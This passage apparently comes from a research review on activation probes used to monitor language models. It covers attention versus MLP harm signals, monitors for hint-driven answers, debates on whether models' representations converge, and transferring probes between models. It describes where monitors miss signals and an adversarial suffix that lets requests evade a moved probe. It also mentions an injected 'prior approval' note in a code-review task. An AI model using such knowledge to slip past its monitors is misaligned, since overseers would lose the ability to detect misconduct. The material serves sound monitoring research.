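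In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compare how well harm can be detected from attention outputs and from MLP outputs, and examine whether the two carry different information. They studied 18 base models and their chat versions, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on each layer's attention output and another on its MLP output, using the same labels and token. Attention had the higher average AUROC in all 36 models, and its lead was largest in the early layers.

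To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into scores for vocabulary tokens, as the logit lens does, and computed

refusal evidence = log(sum of exp(score) over refusal tokens) − log(sum of exp(score) over compliance tokens)

Weng and colleagues then calculated how much each block's output changes the refusal evidence. In a simplified case with one token of each kind, if "Sorry" scores 2 and "Sure" scores 1, the refusal evidence is 1. If the MLP output raises "Sorry" to 5, the evidence becomes 4, so the block has added 3. They subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which removes any general tendency to refuse. Summed over the layers, the MLP outputs added more refusal evidence than the attention outputs in all 18 chat models.

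The difference between the two kinds of block therefore remains when the labels and token are the same. Training a base model into a chat model increased the refusal evidence from MLP outputs in all 18 pairs, but it didn't systematically make harm easier to detect. In the typical chat model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 64% of the positive MLP contribution, compared with 23% in the typical base model. This fits Mishra and colleagues' finding that the plan becomes visible in later layers. However, the method may exaggerate the pattern because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. When Weng and colleagues ran six pairs on identical inputs, the increase remained, but its distribution across layers varied.

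The comparison still depends on token position. In six models that reason before answering, harm was easier to detect from attention outputs than from MLP outputs during the reasoning, but the two were about equally good where the answer begins. Evidence of refusal in the MLP outputs stayed weak throughout the reasoning and then jumped at the start of the answer. A monitor that reads an MLP output in the middle of the reasoning could therefore miss a refusal signal that becomes strong once the answer starts.

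Attention revealed harm better in all 36 of these models, yet MLP outputs were best for detecting conversations about chemical weapons. The results may differ because Weng and colleagues averaged the scores of separate probes for each layer, while He and colleagues trained one probe on all layers. If the MLP signal is strong in only a few layers, averaging would hide it, but a combined probe could still use it.

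### The original run or a replay

If text classifiers can match some probes, a monitor may not need the activations from the run that produced the behaviour. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by giving monitors altered versions of the same conversation.

In Oldfield and colleagues' main task, a model reads an online post and decides whether its author was in the wrong. The user also hints at an answer. The model replies with A or B and no written reasoning. The researchers keep only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, so every reply agrees with the user. They run the model again without the hint and label a case positive if the answer changes. The monitor has to identify which replies depended on the hint.

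Their monitor is a small set of extra weights that they attach to the model after it has answered. It can use the stored state from every layer and position, and it answers whether the reply would have been different without the hint. This avoids having to choose one layer or token. They trained a separate monitor on each of four versions:

- **Original:** the exact conversation.
- **Paraphrased:** the user's text in different words.
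- **Serialised:** the same text, packed into one user message with tags for each speaker.
- **System-prompted:** the same conversation after an added message explaining that it is a replay.

Each monitor had to predict the model's behaviour in the original run. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs.

| Version or baseline | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
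| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations outperformed the best altered version only slightly, by at most 0.014, and for Gemma-4-12B the uncertainty range included zero. Changing the wording reduced performance more than changing the format did. A separate check confirmed that this type of monitor can detect information that is absent from the text. Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to the residual stream or subtracted it, and the monitor could distinguish the two cases when the vector was large enough.

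The last row of the table is a baseline that compares the probabilities the model gave to A and B, without using the network's internals. The theory is that a model with little confidence in the hinted answer probably changed its answer because of the hint. An operator with access to these probabilities could get most of the benefit without a trained monitor. But the results depended on the model in a second task, where an agent decided whether to accept a code change that came with an injected note claiming prior approval. On Qwen3-14B, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing, while the monitor of the original run reached 0.94. On Gemma-4-12B, the baseline scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference within the uncertainty.

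All the methods did worse on unstable cases, where paraphrasing the post changed whether the answer depended on the hint. The probability baseline's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest. The original activations were often more useful here, and the monitor of the original run had the highest average on every model. A high overall score can therefore hide poorer performance on the cases where the model's behaviour is most sensitive to wording.

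Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on runs without the hint, to predict whether adding it would change the answer. On Qwen3-14B, the original activations again worked best. The monitor can therefore use signs that the model is susceptible to the hint before the model has read it.

An operator can keep this small advantage without saving the activations, as long as they keep the exact transcript, its original formatting and the old model. Oldfield and colleagues reconstructed their "original" state by running the exact tokens through the same model again, and monitors trained on it did almost as well as monitors trained during the live run. The study's models only had to choose between two answers, so it didn't cover long agent tasks, where reconstruction may be harder.

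## Whether models' representations converge

Researchers fitted nearly all the internal monitors described so far to one model at a time. If different models came to represent inputs in much the same way, an operator might fit one monitor and use it on all of them. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether models' representations are becoming more alike, and several papers in 2026 drew conflicting conclusions from largely the same models and data.

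### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different designs, training data and objectives are converging on one way of representing the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and texts correspond to the shadows, and models increasingly recover the reality behind them.

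Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. Larger models can also get closer to the best solution, if there is one, and networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world where each event has exactly one image and exactly one description. In that world, two models that learn which observations tend to occur together would assign the same similarity to every pair of events, whether they learn from images or descriptions. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

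In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a benchmark of other visual tasks represented the photographs more similarly to one another than weak models did. They then took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

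### Neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment

The figure of 0.16 is a mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item i, we find the k items closest to it in model A and the k closest in model B, and count how many appear in both sets:

overlap = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)| / k

where n is the number of items and Nₖᴬ(i) is the set of i's k nearest neighbours in A. Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so 0.16 means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models.

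Here is an example with five requests and k = 2, in which each model represents a request by a single number.

| Request | Number in A | Number in B | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 3, 5 | 1, 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 2 of 2 |

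The models share 5 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.5, the same as expected by chance. Each request has four possible neighbours, and two random pairs drawn from those four share one of their two members on average.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Bali and colleagues used for residual streams, takes account of all the similarities instead of only the closest ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per item and one column per coordinate, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version is

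CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a more intuitive description. We can write down each model's table of similarities between all pairs of items, centre the two tables, and treat each as one long vector. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these vectors. Besides ignoring rotations, it doesn't change if we multiply all of a model's activations by the same number, but it does change if we stretch some directions more than others.

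With one coordinate per model, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of numbers. In the example it is 0.70, well above the average of 0.25 that random pairing would give. So the same two models look fairly similar by CKA but no more similar than chance by neighbour overlap. Five items are too few to conclude anything about real models, but the two measures can give conflicting results on large datasets too. When Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

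### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that large models can look more alike than small ones purely because of their size. The chance level of CKA grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so in wide models CKA is well above zero even when the two sets of activations are unrelated. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, however wide the models are. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, it is about 0.01.

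Depth has a similar effect because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs of layers to compare, while two 30-layer models have 900, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with random permutations. They shuffle the captions so that images no longer go with their own captions, then repeat the entire comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance scores exceed at most about 5% of the time, and compute

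calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

If the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. Raw scores at or below τ become 0, and a raw score of 1 stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on the global arrangement of inputs, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

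This weakens the original paper less than it may seem to, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, and that evidence held up. Gröger and colleagues also present their hypothesis as a refinement, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

### Close neighbours and exact distances

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% and may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their sets of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

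Koepke and colleagues explain the fall in overlap with the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbours are cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. The models agree on the broad category but not on the details within it. The overlap was stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the collection, which fits this explanation. They also found that the original trend levelled off for recent language models.

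*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that the contrast between local and global had confused two questions, because neighbour overlap compares which items belong together, while CKA compares numerical similarities. To separate these questions, the paper used a global measure that ignores exact distances. It compares minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. In the five-request example, A's tree has the links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and B's has 1–2, 2–4, 3–4 and 3–5. They share two of four links, so the tree overlap is 0.5.

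Tree overlap generally rose with model capability even after calibration. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight if the models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths after putting the two models on a common scale, and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 with τ = 1, 0.39 with τ = 0.1, and almost zero with τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original value, and neighbour overlap fell about as much. Some decline is unavoidable because a stricter test always lowers the weights, but the rise with capability also flattened as the test became stricter. The models seem to be converging more on which items belong together than on how far apart they are.

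### A reply about the calibration

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argued that these papers disagree largely because they test different kinds of similarity. They also found that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove or even reverse a trend in CKA.

The threshold for such a maximum tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score. For CKA, the average chance score of a pair is

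√(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)

where PR, the participation ratio, measures roughly how many directions a layer's activations vary along. With 1,024 items and a ratio of 100 in both layers, this gives about 0.10. If larger models have a layer whose activity is spread over many more directions, the threshold can rise faster than the score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so the large model now looks less similar to the vision model than the small one does.

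Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models. A value of 1 means CKA always rises with size.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

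That conclusion seems right, but the reply doesn't establish that global convergence is happening. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results rest on three model sizes each. For LLaMA-1, the trend also reversed when Shi and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, which they hadn't expected. The results depend heavily on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues had clipped unusually large values before rescaling each vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping for BLOOMZ's middle layers, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap, which had survived calibration, went from 0.84 to −0.92.

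They also qualify the other two papers. About 88% of the links that two spanning trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as a nearest-neighbour measure with k = 1. The drop that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to the scale of the test, because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a denser collection.

How much the overlap falls as the dataset grows depends on the models. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection of captioned images from 256 to 16,384 items, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it barely changed for pairs of Pythia models trained from different random seeds. This is encouraging for an operator whose developer retrains the same design, although the test covered only four pairs of one fairly small model.

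### Untrained networks

Shuffling shows what score two unrelated sets of activations would get, but not how much of the similarity comes from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) addressed this by comparing language models with untrained versions that had random weights. The study tested 14 models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations.

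The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones. Their average CKA was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after, and their neighbour overlap was 0.592 before and 0.435 after. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture and that training makes models less similar.

The control shows that a high similarity score is not, by itself, evidence that two models have learned the same thing. Chance is unlikely to explain the similarity between untrained networks, at least for neighbour overlap, because two random sets of five neighbours out of 799 would overlap by less than 0.01 on average. The untrained networks probably respond alike to simple properties of the text, such as which words it contains. Permutation calibration wouldn't correct for this, because shuffling the texts destroys the likeness, so it is missing from the baseline that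 the score is compared with.

But the control doesn't show that trained models have learned nothing in common. Two models could lose some of their initial similarity in word patterns during training, gain a shared representation of harmful intent, and still end up with a lower overall score. The control also doesn't contradict the claim that trained models become more alike as they become more capable, because it compares trained models with untrained ones, not weak models with strong ones.

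Usama and Chang also found that the models were similar mostly in how they process the question. They split each network at the layer where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The earlier score is close to that of the untrained networks, so training may separate models mainly in their later layers.

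This difference matters for the choice of monitor. A monitor may be able to detect an input property, such as whether a request is harmful, from early processing alone. Correctness is a model behaviour, and by construction its signal appears only in the layers where these models had little in common. The same may be true of other behaviours, such as giving in to a user's bias, but Usama and Chang tested only correctness.

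### From convergence to a shared monitor

The hypothesis suggests the following argument for sharing monitors:

1. As models become more capable, their representations grow more alike.
2. This likeness covers the property that the monitor is meant to detect.
3. A decision rule fitted on one model still works after a map has matched the two models' activations.
4. So an operator can fit a monitor once and use it on later models without new labels.

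Some evidence supports the claim that models grow more alike. Several groups found that the representations of more capable language models share more neighbours with those of vision models, at least on the original 1,024 items. But the trend weakened for recent models and depends on how the activations are prepared, and it is unresolved whether global similarity also grows. These studies mostly compare language models with vision models, while an operator wants to replace one language model with another.

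Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models using representational similarity analysis, which Lan and colleagues used for features. The models' distances between texts correlated at about 0.53 across all pairs of texts but only about 0.10 across the closest pairs. This does not necessarily conflict with the agreement that Gröger and colleagues found in local neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla measured how much agreement there is. Correlations also tend to be lower among close pairs because their distances vary less.

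For an operator replacing one model with another, it is enough that the two are already alike in the relevant respect, even if models in general are not becoming more alike. A trend toward similarity matters for predicting whether a monitor will also work on models that don't exist yet.

The claim that the likeness covers the monitored property is harder to support, because a single similarity score is weak evidence about any one property. Suppose model A has two unrelated coordinates, topic with variance 9 and harm with variance 1, and model B has only the topic coordinate. Their CKA is 0.99, although no monitor could detect harm in B. Now suppose B has both coordinates, but with topic shrunk to a third of its size and harm tripled. CKA is only 0.22, yet a linear map recovers A's activations exactly from B's, and A's probe would work on the recovered activations. This kind of stretching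 can leave a model's behaviour unchanged, as the symmetry argument showed. A high CKA score is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for sharing a probe.

Tests of specific distinctions are more informative, and their results vary. Wu and Khosla found a correlation of 0.33 between models among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content, compared with 0.48 among unrelated sentences. When they altered the sentences given to one of the two models, changes in logical scope, such as what a "not" applies to, reduced the agreement much more than changes in who did what to whom. A similarity score may therefore depend very little on whether a user is planning an attack or describing one they suffered, a distinction a monitor would have to make.

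Models' representations may be less alike for rare concepts. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that representations are similar across models because each model represents an object as a sum of directions for its attributes. Two models can then give an object the same neighbours, which share many of its attributes, even if they weight the attributes differently and so give different distances. On this account, scarce training data makes a representation noisier. Consistent with this, Bangachev and colleagues found that representations in language models and text-embedding models were less alike for rarer words. They tested single English words, not kinds of misconduct, but a monitor for something unusual may well face the same difficulty.

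*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a more philosophical objection, that similarity between models doesn't establish what their internal states represent. Landau and Keren borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a state that normally responds to dogs also responds to a horse in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state stands for dogs or for anything that looks like a dog. Two models could likewise agree on every request in a test because both detect the topic of weapons instead of harmful intent. Landau and Keren recommend studying what later parts of the network do with a state. An operator could start with a simpler check, testing the models on harmless requests about weapons and harmful requests that don't mention weapons.

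Current evidence supports a broad similarity between models, strongest in how they process their inputs. It doesn't establish that the similarity extends to rare misconduct or to what a particular model is about to do.

None of these similarity scores can show that a decision rule will still work on another model. Usama and Chang tested this kind of transfer for correctness and got 66% accuracy, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A proper test would fit the map between the models on ordinary unlabelled text, then freeze the probe and its threshold and measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate on the new model. It should include a probe refitted on the new model, to show how much performance is lost in the transfer, and a text classifier, to show whether the activations add anything beyond the text. When the probe targets a model behaviour,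 cases where the two models behave differently are the most informative, because otherwise the probe could succeed just by predicting what the old model would have done. Researchers also shouldn't rely on a similarity score to choose which models to pair, since a closer fit between two models doesn't necessarily make a probe transfer better.

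## Moving a probe from one model to another

A probe's weights refer to one model's coordinates, so moving them unchanged to another model usually fails, even when the two models have the same shape. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a probe from one can run unchanged on the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, and the probes did no better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.48 on trivia questions and 0.50 on a safety task.

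Bakker and Louizos avoided this problem in October 2026 by describing each input by its angles to a set of shared texts, called anchors. A month later, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) used shared texts to rotate the old probe into the new model's coordinates. Neither method needs labels from the new model, but the two teams disagree about how well the angles work.

### Matching two models with shared sentences

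The rotation method starts by running the same sentences through both models. Put model A's activations in the rows of a matrix A and model B's in the same rows of a matrix B, after subtracting each model's average. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the R that minimises

‖AR − B‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve distances and angles. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to align activations from different languages, gives the standard solution. We compute M = AᵀB, split it by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, and take R = UVᵀ. Dropping Σ removes the stretching and keeps U and V, which only rotate or reflect.

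Here is an example with four neutral sentences and two numbers per activation.

| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

M has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0). Its stretching factors are 8 and 2, and dropping them leaves R with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This is the 90-degree rotation from the earlier symmetry example, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so turning the probe from (1, 0) to (0, 1) restores its original scores, as it did there. The operator rotates the probe once in advance, so monitoring the new model still takes a single dot product.

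Real models match only approximately, and their activations often differ in number of dimensions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal dimensions as a requirement of the method. Alpman and Altun use a variant that allows unequal dimensions, but it preserves distances only within the directions that the sentences cover, and 600 sentences cover at most 599 independent directions.

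The other method describes each input by its relation to the anchors. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, defined the relative representation of an input x as

r(x) = (s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ)))

where h(x) is the activation for x, a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, and s measures similarity. Moschella and colleagues used the cosine. Bakker and Louizos use the angle itself:

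s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖))

The list has k numbers however long the activations are, so a probe trained on it in one model can run on another.

In the example, sentences 1 and 3 can serve as anchors. In model A, the harmful request from the symmetry example, (2, 1), is 27 degrees from sentence 1 and 63 degrees from sentence 3, while the harmless one, (−1, −3), is 108 and 162 degrees away. The angles are the same in model B because the requests and anchors have rotated together. A rule that flags a request when its angle to sentence 1 is below 90 degrees therefore works in both models.

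Rotating or rescaling all the activations doesn't change the angles between them, but adding the same vector to every activation does. Suppose model B also adds (3, 0) to every activation. The harmless request then moves from (3, −1) to (6, −1), and sentence 1 from (0, 2) to (3, 2). They are now only 43 degrees apart, so the rule raises a false alarm. The Procrustes method avoids this by first subtracting each model's average activation, which researchers can also do before computing angles.

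### Probes trained on angles

Bakker and Louizos join the residual-stream vectors from all layers into one long vector before they compute angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. Their anchors are 300 or 600 examples from each task's training data. For trivia and safety they used a pool of six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and for mathematics a pool of four with 4 to 12 billion. Each model in turn served as the new one. They measured the result as

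share kept = (AUROC of the moved probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of a probe trained on the new model − 0.5)

Both probes in this formula read angles.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | The option the model is about to choose | 99.1% |
| Trivia | The correct option | 90.7% |
| Safety | Whether Llama Guard 3 labels the model's reply unsafe | 85.0% |
| Mathematics | Whether the model's solution will be correct, judging by its first 128 tokens | 88.1% |

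For these figures, Bakker and Louizos chose the old model whose probe had worked best on the other labelled models in the pool, which an operator with only one old model can't do. On BeaverTails, one of the two safety datasets, this choice raised the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.864.

The averages hide some failures. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC for the correct option fell from 0.891 to 0.725 without this choice of source, keeping only 58% of its margin above chance. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, where transferred probes averaged 0.464, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models, answering 56% of these two-option questions correctly. Across all the trivia sets, probes transferred better to models that answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

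One possible explanation is that these probes partly detect which answer the model is about to give. That is nearly the same as detecting the correct answer when the model is usually right, but in Llama-3.2-3B it would identify the correct answer little better than chance.

Another failure is harder to explain. On mathematics, probes moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. The information was present in GPT-OSS, but the transferred probes didn't detect it. Bakker and Louizos mention the model's mixture-of-experts architecture as a possible cause, but trivia probes transferred to it well.

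The losses are also larger at a fixed false-alarm rate. At 10% false alarms, the moved probes caught 64% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails, compared with 82% for probes trained on the new model. On Toxic-chat, the other safety dataset, they caught 53%, compared with 66%. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would need a much lower false-alarm rate, where the gap could be even wider.

### Keeping a probe after fine-tuning

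Bakker and Louizos also tested probes after smaller changes to the same model. They trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models to recognise unsafe requests, froze the probes, and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals.

| Model | Ordinary probes: AUROC lost | Probes on angles, six layers together: AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.001–0.012 |

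Storing the weights at lower precision did less damage. It cost ordinary probes at most 0.036 and the probes on angles at most 0.004.

Some of the advantage may come from the number of layers rather than the angles, since the more robust probes combined six layers and the ordinary probes each read one. When Bakker and Louizos computed angles at single layers, the probes on the 7B model lost 0.065 to 0.130, more than ordinary probes did. An ordinary probe on all six layers would be a useful comparison, but their results for updated models don't include one.

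This test used the anchor activations from the original model. Recomputing them with the updated model didn't reliably help, and for some 3B updates it nearly doubled the loss. This fits the expectation that fine-tuning leaves much of the old coordinate system in place. After a small update, an operator can therefore try the existing anchor activations first, but a replacement model needs its own.

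### Rotated probes on 30 pairs of models

Alpman and Altun moved probes between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They moved probes from each model to each of the other five, which gives 30 source-target pairs. Their probes read the last token before the reply, at a layer 60% of the way through the network. They fitted each rotation on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia.

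The table gives the results of mean-difference probes on the first 12 pairs, all between Qwen and Gemma models. The scores and shares are medians, so the shares can't be calculated exactly from the scores.

| Distinction | Trained on the new model | Moved | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
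| Hard and easy mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True and false statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

In the other 18 pairs, which involved Llama or OLMo, the moved probe achieved between 87% and 99% of what a mean-difference probe on the new model achieved on the same tasks. A mean-difference probe isn't always the best one available, though. On TruthfulQA, the moved probe achieved only 74% of what a logistic probe trained on the new model did.

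On XSTest, at a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, the moved probes caught 81% of harmful requests, compared with 86% for probes trained on the new model. That threshold was set using XSTest's own harmless requests. When Alpman and Altun set it using harmless prompts from another dataset, false alarms rose to 31% for the moved probes and 27% for the probes trained on the new model, so most of the increase did not come from moving the probe. With either kind of probe, an operator would need typical harmless traffic from the new model to set the threshold.

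Two harder tests concerned prompt injections. In documents of about 4,000 tokens, probes trained on short prompts and then moved to the new model scored between 0.72 and 0.76. Probes trained on the new model with short prompts did little better, at 0.77, while a word-count classifier for long documents reached 0.84. The length of the training texts therefore seems to matter more here than the move between models.

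In the other test, an attacker had 20 attempts to find a suffix that lowered the probe's score. The moved probe's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.95, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only half of the attacks. Combining probes from four layers raised this to 64%, well below the 83% for a probe trained on the new model. Moving the probe may have made it easier to evade in this test, though the AUROC barely reflects this.

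### Why mean-difference probes travel best

Logistic-regression probes and mean-difference probes often detect a property about equally well within one model. When moved to another model, mean-difference probes did better on XSTest, MATH-500 and sycophancy. On XSTest they scored 0.97, compared with 0.91 for logistic-regression probes.

The earlier example with two noisy numbers helps explain this. The Fisher direction, (9, 1), had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the mean difference, (1, 1), because it put most of its weight on the less noisy first number.

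If the first number no longer separates the classes after the move, the averages differ by (0, 2), with the same noise as before. The AUROC then falls to about 0.67 for the mean difference and 0.56 for the Fisher direction, which put most of its weight on the first number.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. Alpman and Altun found that low-variance directions match less well across models than high-variance ones. They also added an increasing constant to the variances, which gradually changed the probe from a nearly unmodified Fisher direction to the mean difference. As they did so, the moved probe's AUROC rose steadily on all four tasks, from 0.60 to 0.82 on TruthfulQA and from 0.61 to 0.78 on MATH-500.

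The best probe for the old model may therefore transfer poorly. In the last step towards the mean difference, performance on TruthfulQA fell from 0.93 to 0.87 on the old model, which supplied the labels, but rose slightly on the new one. A designer who tunes a logistic probe only on the old model would miss this trade-off.

Noise from small training sets can't fully explain the advantage of mean-difference probes. Alpman and Altun had predicted that this advantage would shrink with more training examples, but it didn't shrink clearly on any task. On TruthfulQA, with the added constant held fixed, going from 30 to 300 examples raised a probe's score on its own model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered its score after a move from 0.72 to 0.62. The probe seems to have learned patterns specific to the original model. Mean-difference probes had no advantage on prompt injections from a new dataset, where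 they scored 0.78 after a move and logistic probes scored 0.83.

### Why a closer fit transfers worse

A map that can stretch as well as rotate will normally match the anchors more closely. Alpman and Altun tried several such maps, including small neural networks and ridge regression, which fits a linear map with a penalty on large weights. With 20,000 anchor sentences, ridge regression explained 66% of the variation in the other model's activations, while a rotation with one overall scale factor explained 41%. Yet mean-difference probes had an average AUROC of 0.89 with the rotation and 0.87 with ridge regression. The rotation gave better transfer than any of the more flexible maps at every number of anchors tested.

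This happens because the maps are fitted to neutral sentences, and 97% of the variation in those sentences was in the leading quarter of directions. A regression can therefore fit the sentences well while shrinking the other directions, where its predictions are less reliable. Ridge regression kept about 88% of the size of the leading quarter and about 12% of the size of the last quarter.

Suppose a probe has a weight of 1 on both the leading quarter and the last quarter. Ridge regression changes these weights to about 0.88 and 0.12, which turns the probe 37 degrees from its original direction. The rotation keeps the two weights equal. On MATH-500, about 40% of the probe's squared length lay outside the leading quarter, so the distortion from ridge regression can matter.

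*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in maps between language models trained on different languages. More flexible maps had lower reconstruction error but were worse at finding a sentence's translation.

On some tasks, the choice of anchors mattered more than their number. Replacing the 600 SQuAD sentences with an equal mix of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text raised mean-difference transfer from 0.78 to 0.89 on the new prompt-injection dataset, a better result than with 5,000 SQuAD sentences. Using unlabelled examples from the task itself raised transfer on TruthfulQA from 0.81 to 0.86, partly because they shared its template.

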